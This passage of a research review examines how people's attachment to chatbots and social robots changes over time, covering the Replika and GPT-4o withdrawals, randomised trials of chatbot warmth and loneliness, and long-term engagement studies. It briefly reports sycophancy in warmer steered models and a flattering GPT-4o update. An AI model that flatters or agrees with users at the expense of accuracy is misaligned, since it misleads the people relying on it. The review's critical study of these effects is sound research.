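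The posts became sadder, angrier and more fearful, and moderators put up links to suicide prevention hotlines. De Freitas and colleagues interpret this as mourning and worsening mental health, but a program that labels posts as sad does not measure anyone's mental health. The posts also come only from people who chose to write. Posting roughly quadrupled, and people who were content had less reason to join in, so the analysis shows that the change upset many users but not what proportion of all users.

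Two surveys help show what those users thought they had lost. In one, 101 members of Replika communities on Reddit rated their Replika as closer than a close friend but not as close as a close family member. In the other, 120 users rated how much they would mourn various things if they ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, Replika averaged 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing their favourite app as at losing Replika, but to mourn Replika more. Both groups came from online communities of enthusiasts, and Replika's chief executive helped distribute the second survey, so the typical user may care much less.

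De Freitas and colleagues propose that users mourned because they saw the updated chatbot as a different individual. On this view, people who talk to a companion for months come to expect a consistent character as well as good replies, and coldness or rejection disrupts that expectation more than losing a function would. In March 2023 the company acknowledged this expectation, which new users could not have had, by letting people who had joined before February restore their old Replika.

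The expectation model from consumer research also predicts that long-term users will be more disappointed by such a change than new ones. In the earlier example, satisfaction was half the expected quality, plus actual quality minus expected quality. A long-term user who expects 7 and gets 7 has a satisfaction of 3.5. If the company cuts quality to 5, that falls to 1.5, while a newcomer who expects 5 and gets 5 has 2.5. The figures are invented, but they show how two people can judge the same chatbot differently because one of them is used to a better version. A test with only new users would miss this disappointment. However, the model has no term for mourning and treats a changed personality only as lower quality.

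### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users of ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, reacted similarly in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5. They protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that they called the newer models cold and robotic, and that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. In early 2026 the company announced that it would end API access to the model that February.

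For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), researchers coded 1,482 posts from the backlash and found that attachment was only part of the complaint. About 27% of the posts expressed some bond with the model, such as companionship, and 13% described depending on it for work. Because 6% did both, roughly two-thirds did neither. Many users objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice, and paying customers in particular treated the right to select a model as a matter of principle.

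A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), covers more than 57,000 posts that the researchers could assign to a theme. About 15% mainly discussed experiences with GPT-4o, and slightly more discussed how OpenAI had responded and whether users could trust it. Another 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. The posts come from a campaign to bring the model back, so these percentages describe the campaigners' arguments. They don't show how many ChatGPT users preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the switch.

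Researchers disagree about how to interpret the protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites attachment research that would support treating it as grief rather than a rational judgement of lost capability. Some users in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* argued the opposite, because they had spent months fitting GPT-4o into their work and lost it without notice. Both interpretations can be right about different people. In the comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), one Japanese user described crying all morning over a lost friend, while an English-speaking user complained that the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself.

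Missing a model is also weak evidence that it was good for its users. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and people can miss flattery as much as good advice. The protests do show that people expected things of a general assistant that its maker had never promised, including that it would keep its manner and that they would have a say in its replacement. Skjuve had identified the underlying problem among Replika users, one of whom told her they could never bring themselves to delete the chatbot. These users depend on a company that can alter or withdraw it whenever it likes.

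## Randomised trials of repeated exposure

People who mourned Replika or GPT-4o had picked the chatbot themselves and used it as much as they liked. Their attachment may have come from the chatbot's manner or from whatever first drew them to it. In a randomised trial, researchers assign agents at random, so the groups should be similar at the start and any later difference between them probably comes from the agent. If researchers also question participants repeatedly, they can see whether the difference lasts.

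*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed trial of this kind. UK adults talked for four weeks with chatbots that differed in how strongly they invited a personal bond.

### Setting how warm a chatbot is

Kirk and colleagues call a chatbot relationship-seeking if it invites a bond, for instance by joking, claiming feelings, or revealing more about itself over time. A written instruction can produce this behaviour, but participants could undo it by telling the chatbot to act more like a tool, so the researchers changed the model's internal calculations instead.

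They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that Meta lets others download and modify. The model processes text in layers, and each layer passes long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers added to the activations at layer 31:

new activations = old activations + λ × *v*

Here *v* is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. At λ = 1 the model is at its warmest, at λ = −1 it is cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaves as usual. The trial also used λ = 0.5 and λ = −0.5.

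To find *v*, the team had language models write nearly 16,000 training examples, each with a warm and a cold reply to the same conversation. A training procedure then adjusted *v* to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

−log σ( *d* × 0.1 × [change in log-probability of the warm reply − change in log-probability of the cold reply] )

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and larger inputs give larger outputs. For each example, *d* is randomly set to 1 or −1, and the changes are those that result from adding *d* × *v* to the activations. The quantity shrinks if adding *v* favours the warm reply when *d* is 1, or if subtracting *v* favours the cold reply when *d* is −1. The same vector therefore works in both directions, and the rest of the model is unchanged.

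The steering was hard to undo. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the steered model's warmth changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given only written instructions. The unsteered model also changed its style when asked, so the main comparisons are between the two warm versions and the two cold ones.

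The warmer versions were also more sycophantic, meaning they flattered or agreed with the user at the expense of accuracy. At settings slightly beyond those in the trial, the sycophancy score rose from 37% for the coldest version to 89% for the warmest. People who liked the warm versions may have liked the agreement as much as the friendliness, and the trial can't separate the two.

### Twenty conversations with a warm or a cold chatbot

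The main trial enrolled a sample of 2,028 adults that matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The trial randomised the model's warmth, whether participants discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 on how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. On Fridays they also answered questions about attachment.

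Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 took part on the last day, and the groups lost people at similar rates. Survivor bias is therefore unlikely to explain these results, although it could have produced the recovery in the Karotz panel.

In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later. Participants in both studies came from the same pool, but they were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or 20. Comparisons between the two studies are therefore weaker evidence than comparisons between warm and cold versions within either study.

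After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the lead was down to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Twenty sessions have 19 intervals between them, which gives:

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Warm versions' lead at session 1 | 11 |
| Fall in ratings of the warm versions (19 × 0.17) | 3.2 |
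| Rise in ratings of the cold versions (19 × 0.19) | 3.6 |
| Lead at session 20 (11 − 3.2 − 3.6) | 4.2 |

Roughly half of the change came from people tiring of the warm model, and the rest from people coming to like the cold one more. Novelty wearing off would explain only the first half. Boredom with the study or practice with the rating scale can't easily explain the pattern, because both groups had the same number of sessions but their ratings moved in opposite directions.

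A researcher who followed only the warm versions would have found a drop of three points in a month on a 100-point scale, which would have seemed minor. Pooling all the versions would have hidden this drop because the two trends nearly cancel. Comparing the versions shows that a test with one conversation would have correctly picked the warm model as the winner but overstated its later lead by a factor of about 2.6.

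These slopes come from straight-line fits, so they can't show whether most of the change came early, as it usually does with habituation. If the lead shrank at a constant rate, it would disappear after about 31 sessions, but the trial provides no evidence beyond the twentieth.

It is also unclear why participants came to like the cold versions more. They may have grown used to the formal manner, learned what the model was good for, or lowered their expectations after a disappointing start. Participants were paid £12 an hour to continue. Outside a trial, someone who found the chatbot dull might stop using it before coming to like it.

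### Helpfulness, topic and dose

People rated the warm and cold versions almost equally helpful, with an average difference of 0.2 points and no detectable change over the month, so a single conversation would have been enough to show this result. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people find a warm chatbot less appealing over time but continue to judge it just as useful.

That conclusion does not extend to the topic of conversation. Relative to policy conversations, personal conversations became less helpful by 0.28 points per session. They averaged 4.3 points lower over the month. If the gap widened linearly, it grew from about 2 points at the start to about 7 at the end. Participants chose from a menu of 25 topics, so perhaps they began with the problems that mattered most to them and later had less to talk about.

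At the first session, people found the personal conversations 2.6 points more engaging than the policy conversations. The difference fell by 0.22 points a session, so by the twentieth they found the personal conversations about 1.6 points less engaging. Someone choosing between the two after one session would therefore have picked the type that people later found less engaging.

Ratings peaked at a warmth level of λ = 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones tended to be warmer. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already approaching the level people liked most.

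Memory of earlier conversations made no detectable difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the model, which is surprising given the complaints about Mitsuku's forgetfulness. People did notice the memory, scoring the model 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember, against 33.0 without it. But even among the versions without memory, people thought the warm ones remembered more than the cold ones, so a friendly manner may partly make up for forgetting.

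### Growing attachment and shrinking rapport

The researchers used weekly questions to test whether wanting an agent can grow while liking it fades. As a sign of wanting, they asked how far people agreed with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement averaged 6 points higher for the warm versions. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for warmer ones.

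Most of this rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the model. The same question now meant something different, because earlier in the month "finished this week" meant a break until Monday. Part of the apparent growth in attachment may therefore be sadness that the trial was ending, which people might have felt just as strongly if it had stopped after two weeks.

Meanwhile, ratings of how connected and understood people felt fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster for warmer ones, although the warm versions were rated 10 points higher on average. In a growing friendship, one would expect sadness at parting and a sense of being understood to rise together.

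At the end, participants could say goodbye to the model before the researchers shut it down, or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra, unpaid time, but 44% did it. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had talked to the model once, though people were not randomly assigned to these studies. The rate of goodbyes did not differ on average between warm and cold versions, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Of those, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version. People may therefore say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity as well as attachment.

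Using a warm version for a month, rather than a cold one, also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points. Warmth made no detectable difference among people who had only one conversation, but they answered a month later, so an initial effect might have faded.

Averages can't show whether the people who liked the model less also wanted it more. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated each participant's trends in liking and in sadness at separation, and grouped participants by the direction of each trend.

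| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

In 23.0% of participants, wanting the model increased while liking it decreased, a pattern the researchers call a sign of dependency. Wanting rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 41.1%, so 28% would show both by chance if the two were unrelated (0.682 × 0.411). The actual share is lower, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together. The classification also ignores the size of each change, so a person whose liking fell by a fraction of a point counts the same as one who came to dislike the model.

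The comparison between versions is better evidence, because chance decided who got which. The researchers express it as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must use a warm version instead of a cold one for one more person to show the dependency pattern:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share with a warm version − share with a cold version)

The number needed to harm was 23, a difference of about four percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. The number needed to harm was also 23 for personal conversations compared with policy ones, and 11 for personal conversations with a warm version compared with policy conversations with a cold one. "Harm" here means falling into one cell of the table, not being diagnosed with a dependency. The researchers used a one-sided test, looking only for an increase in risk, which makes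 it easier to reach statistical significance.

The trial found no detectable benefit to mental or social health after a month. Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social contact before and after the trial. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones had no measurable effect on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations), and the estimated effect on social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make anything larger than a very small average effect unlikely. People felt slightly better just after talking to a warm version, but this effect also faded over the month.

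People who had personal conversations ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm, because compared with people who had a single conversation, the policy group improved and the personal group stayed the same. That comparison is again not randomised.

People's views of what the model is changed on a different timetable. On a scale from tool to friend, they placed the warm versions 14 points closer to "friend" than the cold ones. This difference was present in the first weekly survey and then held steady, much as Cozmo owners' view of their robot changed early and mostly lasted. After a month with a warm version, people were also somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious, by about 5 points, though most still did not believe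 it.

### Relief after a chat and loneliness later

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) found that a chatbot made people less lonely. Participants talked to a caring GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only reported how lonely they were. Loneliness averaged 36.6 on a 100-point scale before a chat and 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant after that, which looks like a brief novelty effect on top of a steadier benefit.

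The relief seems not to have lasted until the next chat. Before chatting, people averaged 36.6, no better than the control group's scores of 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups. The researchers found lower loneliness in the chatbot group by comparing its scores straight after a chat with the control group's daily scores. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), although the results held when the researchers included those who left.

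Kirk and colleagues found similar results, with a small improvement after each conversation but no lasting change. The two teams' results conflict only if relief from loneliness just after a chat is treated as a lasting reduction.

After a single session, a chatbot can also seem as good as a person at reducing loneliness. In another experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a 15-minute chat with a stranger lowered loneliness by 7.1 points and a chat with a chatbot by 6.8, though these groups had only 46 and 54 people. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested longer use by assigning 296 first-semester students to text another new student, text a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write a brief journal entry every day for two weeks. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students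 who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal.

Students can become friends with each other in a way they can't with a chatbot, but this takes more than 15 minutes. That may be why the human's advantage appeared only in the two-week experiment. But the experiments also used different people and chatbots, so length may not be the whole explanation.

Guingrich and Graziano also gave their control group an activity. For three weeks, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm.

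Some participants did report that Replika affected their dealings with friends and family. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects. The main measure counted any effect, good or bad, so this is not evidence that chatbots harm lonely people. The trial also did not randomise how humanlike Replika seemed to each person, so someone who enjoyed it for another reason might both attribute a mind to it and think it changed their life.

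A larger experiment, in which researchers at CESifo, an economics research network in Munich, followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks, points towards harm. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports their finding that a chatbot may make people feel better about a conversation but leave them lonelier. Like the smaller trials, this experiment distinguishes how people feel about a chat from how lonely they are in general.

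### Does heavier use do harm?

Another possibility is that light use of chatbots helps people and heavy use harms them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics, but had no control group without a chatbot.

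People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end of the month, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use, as it may have among the Character.AI users.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, also reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. One weakness of the early analysis was that it compared people with the same daily use. People assigned the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, while text users typed for 4.4. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore an unusually keen text user, but was compared with typical voice users. Matching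 people this way loses some of the comparability that randomisation gave the groups.

The trial also provides little evidence about fading interest. Daily use barely changed over the four weeks, but participants were required to use it for five minutes a day, and they averaged 5.3.

A year-long survey gives some idea of whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, questioned adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported more emotional isolation on a single-question measure. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict connection.

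The direction of the link therefore depends on the measure. The broader scale is probably more reliable, since the answer to a single question can vary with a person's mood that day. This was a panel study with no random assignment, so a bereavement or a move to another city could have increased both loneliness and chatting. None of the trials described here randomly varied how long people chatted, so the claim that heavy use does harm rests on data from people who chose to be heavy users.

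### Chatbots made for a purpose

The clearest lasting benefits come from apps that try to change what people do or think. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave American students an app called Flourish for six weeks and asked them to use it at least twice a week. Its chatbot, Sunnie, suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment or writing down three good things. The 486 participants came from three colleges, and a control group waited for access.

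Students with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.23 standard deviations in the fourth week and 0.33 in the sixth. They also gained slightly more in belonging and resilience, and their loneliness fell faster. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably. The difference in positive feelings grew, whereas a pure novelty effect should have faded over six weeks. It grew even though the share of students who said they had opened the app at least once in a fortnight fell from 96% to 76%.

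The evidence for these gains is fragile. For most outcomes, the test of whether the groups diverged over time gave a p-value between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight outcomes. Students who waited knew they were going without the app, and those who had it might have benefited from any activity that seemed supportive. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and another owns shares in it.

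A single purposeful conversation can also have effects a week later. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, randomly assigned 254 adults to a survey alone or a survey plus a chatbot conversation of about 20 minutes. The chatbot looked for a painful belief, such as not being good enough, and helped the person question it. A week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the survey-only group, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations.

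After about a month the difference had shrunk to 0.26 because the control group had caught up, with distress 7.3 points below its starting level. The chatbot group had kept its improvement, with a fall of 9.8 points. Breakups usually hurt less with time, so this chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. A third of participants were missing at the one-week survey, and the researchers added the later survey as an exploratory follow-up.

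### Which explanation fits best

The table compares the chatbot trials for which the approximate amount of contact is known.

| Trial | Comparison | Contact with the chatbot | Result for well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Colder version of the same model | 100 to 200 minutes over four weeks | No detectable difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Other ways of using ChatGPT | About 150 minutes over four weeks | No detectable difference |
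| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | At least 210 minutes over three weeks | No significant overall effect |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Surveys only | 105 minutes over one week | Less lonely just after chats |
| Cachia and colleagues | Waiting list | About 30 to 120 minutes over six weeks | Small gains |
| Menzel and colleagues | Surveys only | About 20 minutes, once | Less distress a week later |

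The amount of contact explains little of the difference in results, at least within this range. The benefit was largest with the shortest contact and absent with the longest. Trial length also explains little, since the Flourish trial was the longest and found gains.

Of the differences between the trials, the type of comparison group matches the results most closely. All three trials that found a benefit compared the chatbot with surveys or waiting, while the other three compared it with a different activity or a different chatbot. Li's experiment fits this pattern, because the chatbot did no better than a short journal entry. Part of the benefit may therefore come from doing something every day, or from expecting it to help.

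Kirk and Fang's trials compared versions of a chatbot with one another, so they would have found no difference if every version had helped equally. Warmth or voice added no detectable benefit, but the trials can't show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot.

The chatbots' purpose is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the two with a specific psychological aim were both compared with passive control groups. Li's chatbot, which followed principles from relationship research, did no better than a journal, but it offered support and did not set people tasks. Researchers could test purpose separately by giving one group Sunnie and another a friendly chatbot with no exercises, for the same number of minutes, and questioning both groups on days when they had not used their chatbot.

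### Taking the robot away

Most of these trials measured people while they still had the agent. A withdrawal study removes the agent, which tests more directly whether a benefit carries over to life without it (transfer). A child who names emotions correctly when a robot asks may have learned to understand people or just to answer the robot, and only the first would help once the robot is gone.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, applied this idea to 40 autistic children aged five to nine. All of them had already used Qrobot, a small talking penguin-shaped robot, at home for up to three months. The researchers randomly assigned 20 children to keep it for another eight weeks and 20 to have it put away out of sight. The children who kept it gave it 98 out of 100 for ease of use, so difficulty using the robot can't explain any lack of benefit.

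The table shows average scores at the start and after eight weeks. Higher scores are better for the first three measures, and lower scores are better for the two anxiety measures.

| Measure | Source | Kept the robot | Lost the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation | Guardian | 35.1 to 30.2 | 32.8 to 41.2 |
| Recognising emotions from pictures of eyes | Child's test | 13.8 to 13.3 | 13.8 to 16.6 |
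| Empathy | Guardian | 37.4 to 34.9 | 34.8 to 40.6 |
| Anxiety | Guardian | 37.8 to 32.6 | 40.4 to 40.2 |
| Anxiety and depression | Child | 64.0 to 40.2 | 69.2 to 68.8 |

The children who kept Qrobot became less anxious, while those who lost it improved more in social skills and motivation. One mother said that in the third week her child began bringing her picture books to read together. One boy whose family kept the robot could answer its questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his little sister cried.

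The children also seemed to cope well with the loss, though nobody measured their sadness directly. Guardians often described a short adjustment, and one child asked a few times where the robot was but had adapted after about a week. The nine-year-old who cried when his Luka ran out of battery reacted more strongly, but he had owned his robot for years, while these children had had theirs for months at most.

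The results are hard to interpret mainly because removing a robot also changes how children spend their time. Of the 18 guardians who reported on the withdrawal group at the end, 11 said they had done more activities with the child, such as reading or playing outdoors, and nine mentioned more television or tablet time. If extra time with parents caused the gains, families might get the same result by keeping the robot and reading together more.

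Guardians also knew which group they were in, and three of the five measures depended on their judgement. A parent who has just put the robot away may watch more closely for signs of sociability. The eye test shows the same pattern and is less open to this bias because the children took it themselves. They took it three times, but practice should have helped both groups equally.

The children who lost the robot had been diagnosed with autism for about six months longer on average than the other children, and may have been readier to turn to other people. Adjusting for time since diagnosis and for age did not change the main results. But fewer than 20 children were left in each group, so other differences could easily have gone unnoticed, and there were no logs of how much the children who still had Qrobot used it.

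The children who kept the robot also changed in puzzling ways. Their own anxiety ratings fell by 24 points in eight weeks, and their guardians rated them as less socially motivated. Their situation had stayed the same, so one would expect roughly level scores unless Qrobot's effects were still building. Many of the children were too young to fill in the questionnaire alone, and 70% had it read aloud to them at the start.

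Meng and colleagues interpret the results as a warning that children may practise with the robot instead of with people. But all the children had used Qrobot before the trial, so the gains after its removal could also include skills it had taught them that they only began to use once they turned to their families. A third group of similar children who had never owned the robot would help distinguish these explanations. If Qrobot had taught useful skills, the children who lost it should do better than this group, provided parents in both groups spent equal time with their children.

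## Experiments that try to keep people interested

Meng and colleagues took a robot away to find out what it had been doing for children. Researchers can also change an agent and see whether people lose interest more slowly. If varying the agent's phrases slows the decline, repetition probably contributed to it. The 2007 Robovie trial included behaviours meant to keep people interested, but it had no comparison class.

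A new feature can also make an agent more popular from the start without slowing the decline in use. Suppose people talk to a plain agent five times in the first week and three times in the eighth, and to a friendlier one six times in the first week and four in the eighth. The friendlier agent is more popular in both weeks, but people talk to each agent two fewer times in the eighth week than in the first, so a lack of friendliness doesn't explain the decline.

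Few experiments run long enough to tell these effects apart. Oertel and colleagues searched for papers that explicitly studied long-term engagement and found only four.

### A friendlier exercise adviser

In a trial published in 2005, Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard assigned 101 people to three groups for 30 days. One group talked for about ten minutes a day to Laura, an animated exercise adviser that made small talk, joked, expressed sympathy and referred to earlier conversations. A second group used a version of Laura that did none of this, and a third only recorded their exercise.

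After a week, people rated their bond with the friendly version of Laura at 4.5 on a seven-point scale and their bond with the plain version at 4.3. Near the end of the month, the ratings were 4.6 and 4.3. People with the friendly version also liked it more and were keener to continue, but the two groups did not differ detectably in how often they talked to Laura or how many dropped out. The bond ratings didn't fall in either group, although an early peak might have passed before the first measurement.

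Friendliness made no detectable difference to exercise. In the last week, both groups with Laura were active for at least 30 minutes on just over six days, compared with 5.3 days in the group without Laura. This gap could be due to chance. Laura seemed to help the least active participants (5.7 days against 3.4), but Bickmore and Picard decided to analyze this group separately only after finding that many of the others already exercised enough.

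The conversations with Laura were written to vary from day to day, but most participants found them repetitive at some point. One participant was eager to do whatever Laura asked while every reply seemed new, but could later predict some of the replies.

### Varied phrases and personal stories

Bickmore, Schulman and Yin tested two ways to keep people interested in experiments published in 2010. In the first, 24 people aged 55 to 75 could talk once a day to an animated exercise counsellor at home, and earned a dollar for each day they did. One version always used the same wording, topic order and background picture. The other switched between several phrasings, five topic orders and five backgrounds. After two to five months, participants changed to the other version for another 126 days. Six people dropped out before the change, three from each group.

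People talked to the varied version of the counsellor more often, so variety clearly made it more attractive. Use fell over time, but the evidence that repetition caused the decline is weak. The researchers did not report that use fell more slowly with the varied version. If growing awareness of repetition had driven people away, one would also expect them to find the conversations more repetitive as the months passed, but there was no significant increase.

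In the second experiment, the counsellor told stories to 26 people for about a month. One group heard them as stories about the counsellor's own life and the other as stories about a friend's, in almost the same words. People in the first group talked to the counsellor more often and enjoyed the stories more, and they didn't find it more dishonest. But enjoyment fell by about one point on a five-point scale over the month, and the researchers found no sign that the rate differed between the groups. They blame the small stock of story fragments, which is plausible because both groups' stories came from the same stock. Giving one group more stories would have tested this.

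Fifteen of the 26 participants had been talking to the counsellor before this experiment, and they used it less than the newcomers. This fits novelty decay, especially since people who had stayed that long were presumably among the keener users.

### Being remembered

Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022), in *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship*, tested a robot's use of memory with 46 Dutch schoolchildren, nearly all aged eight to ten. Each child was to have five 15-minute conversations over two months with the robot, Hero, which told a continuing story about competing in the Robot Olympics. From the second session, Hero called 24 of the children by name, brought up their favourite animals and foods, and greeted them with a secret handshake they had helped to invent. The other 22, two of whom dropped out, got a wave and generic remarks of the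 same length.

For the first three sessions, both groups were about equally willing to continue. By the fifth, median willingness was 4.8 out of 5 with memory and 4.3 without. Willingness fell significantly only in the group without memory, although the difference between the two trends narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Closeness to the robot fell in both groups between the third and fifth sessions, to 3.95 with memory and 3.41 without, and these trends clearly differed.

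The memory experiment is better evidence about cause than the variety experiment, because memory slowed a decline. Being treated as a stranger was probably one reason the children lost interest, but not the only one, since they also came to feel less close to the robot that remembered them. Ligthart and colleagues suggest that the children may at first have rated the friendship they imagined and later the one they had, which would be expectation drift. Researchers who stopped after three sessions would have found no benefit from memory on either questionnaire.

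The children may also have enjoyed the handshake more than being remembered. In the memory group, 44% smiled during the handshake, while 14% of the other children smiled when Hero waved. A third group with a fun greeting but no memory would have separated the effect of the greeting from the effect of being remembered.

### A sympathetic chess partner

*Empathic Robots for Long-term Interaction* (Leite, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) tested a robot that combined memory with empathy. Sixteen Portuguese children aged eight or nine played chess with iCat, a cat-like robot, once a week for five weeks. The robot estimated how each child felt from visual cues and the state of the game. If a child seemed unhappy, it offered encouragement or advice, or deliberately played a bad move, which some children took for a mistake. It also recalled who had won the previous game.

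Ratings of engagement, helpfulness and the robot's social presence were about the same in the first and last weeks. In an earlier study by the same group, some ratings of social presence fell over five sessions with a version that lacked the empathic behaviour. Empathy may have prevented a similar decline, but the two studies were separate, and the new version also had a memory. With only 16 children, a moderate decline could also have gone unnoticed.

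Two studies, probably of the same children, reached conflicting results about engagement. *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* describes a robot that adapted to each child for a month. Engagement showed no trend across sessions among the seven children whose recordings were good enough to analyse, but Jain and colleagues found that it declined in every child. Both findings could be correct if the more engaged children accounted for more of the later sessions. A line fitted to all the sessions together could then stay level while each child's engagement fell.

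### A robot, a screen and a paper log

In *Robots at Home*, Kidd and Breazeal (2008) tested whether a robot would hold people's interest longer than a screen. They asked 45 people who wanted to lose weight to record their food and exercise every day for four weeks, with the option of two more. A third used Autom, a talking robot with a moving head and eyes. The others used either a paper log or a touch-screen computer with the same software as Autom but no voice or face.

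On average, people used the robot for 50.6 days, the computer for 36.2 and the paper log for 26.7. The robot's average exceeds the six-week study period because some people kept using it afterward, so the average may depend partly on how soon the researchers collected the robot. The statistical test covers only 33 of the 45 people. If the missing 12 were mostly people who gave up early, the averages are too high.

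The computer displayed the same varied dialogue as the robot, so repetitive wording does not explain why people abandoned the computer sooner. The robot's voice, gaze and movement are more likely reasons. A robot on the kitchen counter may also stay novel for longer than a screen does, and a six-week study is too short to rule that out. In a later trial of homework for cognitive behavioural therapy, engagement likewise rose over time with a robot and fell with a chatbot.

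Weight loss was almost identical, at 2.2% of body weight with the robot, 2.0% with the computer and 2.4% with paper. Kidd and Breazeal had predicted this, because they expected longer use to affect weight only after far more time. They also call longer tracking an indicator of lasting weight loss, but the study was too short to test that.

### New wording every time

Varied wording does not seem to be enough to hold people's interest. The warm chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues used large language models to write each reply afresh, yet they became less engaging over 20 sessions. Memory made no detectable difference in that trial. Perhaps adults don't expect a chatbot to remember them, whereas a child who has told a robot about a pet expects it to remember. Hero also used its memory to choose topics and build a shared ritual, and these uses may matter more than recalling facts.

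The kind of relationship may matter too. Laura's friendliness strengthened the bond but did not significantly improve agreement about tasks and goals, and Bickmore and Picard suggested that a bond alone may not change how much people exercise. In a comparison of human exercise partners with partners built on language models, the humans gave a stronger sense of company, but the artificial partners more reliably established a working relationship focused on the task.

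An agent can also contact people first. *Promoting Physical Activity Through Conversational Agents*, a systematic review, found that many exercise programmes lost their novelty and users then lost interest. It recommends more varied content, and messages timed for when someone has been sitting too long or is behind on their steps. The tone of such messages can have opposite effects in the short and long run. In a 2007 study, Bickmore and colleagues found that people obeyed polite interruptions less often than rude ones but stayed with the programme longer when the interruptions were polite, so a one-day test would have favoured the rude version.

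### Longer use without better results

| What the researchers compared | People and length | Engagement | Result on the agent's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura with and without friendly behaviour | 101 people including controls, 30 days | Stronger bond, similar use | No detectable difference in exercise |
| Exercise counsellor with varied or fixed behaviour | 24 people, six to nine months | More frequent use when varied | Fewer steps when varied |
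| Counsellor's stories about itself or a friend | 26 people, up to 37 days | More frequent use with stories about itself | Fewer steps with stories about itself |
| Autom, a computer or a paper log | 45 people, four to six weeks | Longest use with Autom | Similar weight loss |
| Empathic iCat, with no comparison group | 16 children, five weeks | Steady ratings | No test of chess skill |
| Hero with and without memory | 46 children, two months | More willingness and closeness by the end | No learning or health goal measured |

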